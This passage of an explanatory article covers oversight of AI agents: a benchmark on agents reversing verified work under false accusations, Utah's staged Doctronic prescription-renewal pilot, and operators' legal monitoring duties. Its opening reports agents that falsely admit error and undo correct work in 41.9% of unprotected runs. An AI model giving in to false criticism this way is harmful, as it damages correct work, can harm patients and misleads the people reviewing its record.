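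When an agent corrects its work, that is poor evidence that the work was wrong. A nurse might wrongly tell a renewal agent that it has renewed a drug the patient no longer takes. If the agent then cancels the order, the log will contain an override, an admission of error and a reversal, all of which suggest that the renewal was wrong, when the agent's only mistake was cancelling it.

In tests of two models in four control programs, agents without any safeguard damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. This fell to 13.2% when Mao and colleagues told agents to obtain new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work, and to 10.8% when software checked for signs of a false confession and blocked the next irreversible action. But every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would get a perfect score. Before a clinic adopts such a safeguard, it should also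 test the agent with justified complaints.

### Utah's staged deployment

In a staged deployment, an operator lets an agent act with less supervision as evidence of its reliability grows. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot with Doctronic follows this plan. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) confirms that the pilot began with physician review of every renewal. According to Healthesystems, the first phase covers 250 patients and the second covers the next 1,000. Later random checks cover about 10% of prescriptions, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

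The rule of three shows how much each phase could establish if reviewers found no errors, assuming one decision per patient.

| Phase | Physician review | Highest error rate consistent with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | About 1.2% |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | About 0.3% |
| Later renewals | A random 10% | About 0.1%, after 30,000 renewals |

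Reviewing an order before it goes out protects the patient as well as testing the agent. In the second phase, a patient may already have the wrong drug when a physician notices the error. Accounts of the first threshold differ. Dinsmore gives it as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would mean 2,500 reviews with ten classes. If the threshold were 250 patients in total, each class might get only 25 reviews, and finding no errors in one class would still be consistent with an error rate of about 11%.

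In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests, and physicians would oppose about 65 of them. Those 65 would not necessarily be errors, since some of the physicians may have been too cautious, but they are a good reason to keep reviewing renewals before they reach the pharmacy.

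Deseret News (2026) reported that, before the pilot began, Doctronic had said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The gap between the two figures shows that an operator can't assume a developer's earlier score will carry over to the operator's own use. It doesn't show that the system got worse, because the figures measure different tasks.

The 91% may also be too high, because the verdicts came from Doctronic's own physicians, and physicians who approve or reject an AI's recommendation can defer to it. The sample was also small. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state's AI office has begun an independent review, which would be most informative if the reviewing doctors decided each case before seeing the AI's decision. They should also examine the 28% of cases in which the AI did not recommend renewal, because patients can be harmed by losing a drug they need.

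Other safeguards reduce the number of difficult cases. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot excludes higher-risk medicines and drugs that require regular lab monitoring, and that the AI must pass a case to a physician if it detects a possible drug interaction or a worrying symptom. Excluding drugs that need monitoring could keep out patients like the woman on metformin, since doctors usually check kidney function at least once a year in people who take it. Pharmacists can tell which renewals came from the AI and may refer any of them to a Doctronic physician. A pharmacist who knows the patient may notice something the AI and the first reviewer could not see.

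None of this measures how often the missing records would have changed a decision. The state could find out by obtaining the full medical file for a random sample of renewals, without requiring it for every patient. If 2% of renewals conflicted with something in the full file, a sample of 300 would contain about six of them, and the chance of it containing none would be less than 1 in 400.

This may become easier as the experiment grows. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state's pilots now involve Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Health systems hold laboratory results and hospital admission records that a pharmacy database lacks. But each new company's agent still needs its own sample.

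### What the law requires operators to monitor

Doctronic's monitoring duties come largely from its agreement with Utah. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Healthesystems reports that in the first phase, Doctronic must tell the state every month how many requests it received, how many the AI accepted and denied, and what the supervising physician decided. The state can then calculate how often the physician disagreed with the AI, separately for renewals and refusals.

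US federal agencies have broader duties for "high-impact" AI under the 2025 budget office memorandum. As Ho and colleagues describe it, an agency must test a system under realistic conditions before using it and write an assessment of its benefits and risks for an independent reviewer within the agency to check. It must then keep monitoring the system for changes in how it works. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. They must also avoid contracts that would prevent them from testing a product. The memorandum doesn't bind private hospitals or banks.

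The European Union's AI Act does cover private operators, which it calls deployers. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If they find that it may present a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy. For AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028.

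The Act also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Many defaults happen much later than that, so a bank that wants to compare its agent's decisions with their outcomes will have to keep the logs longer.
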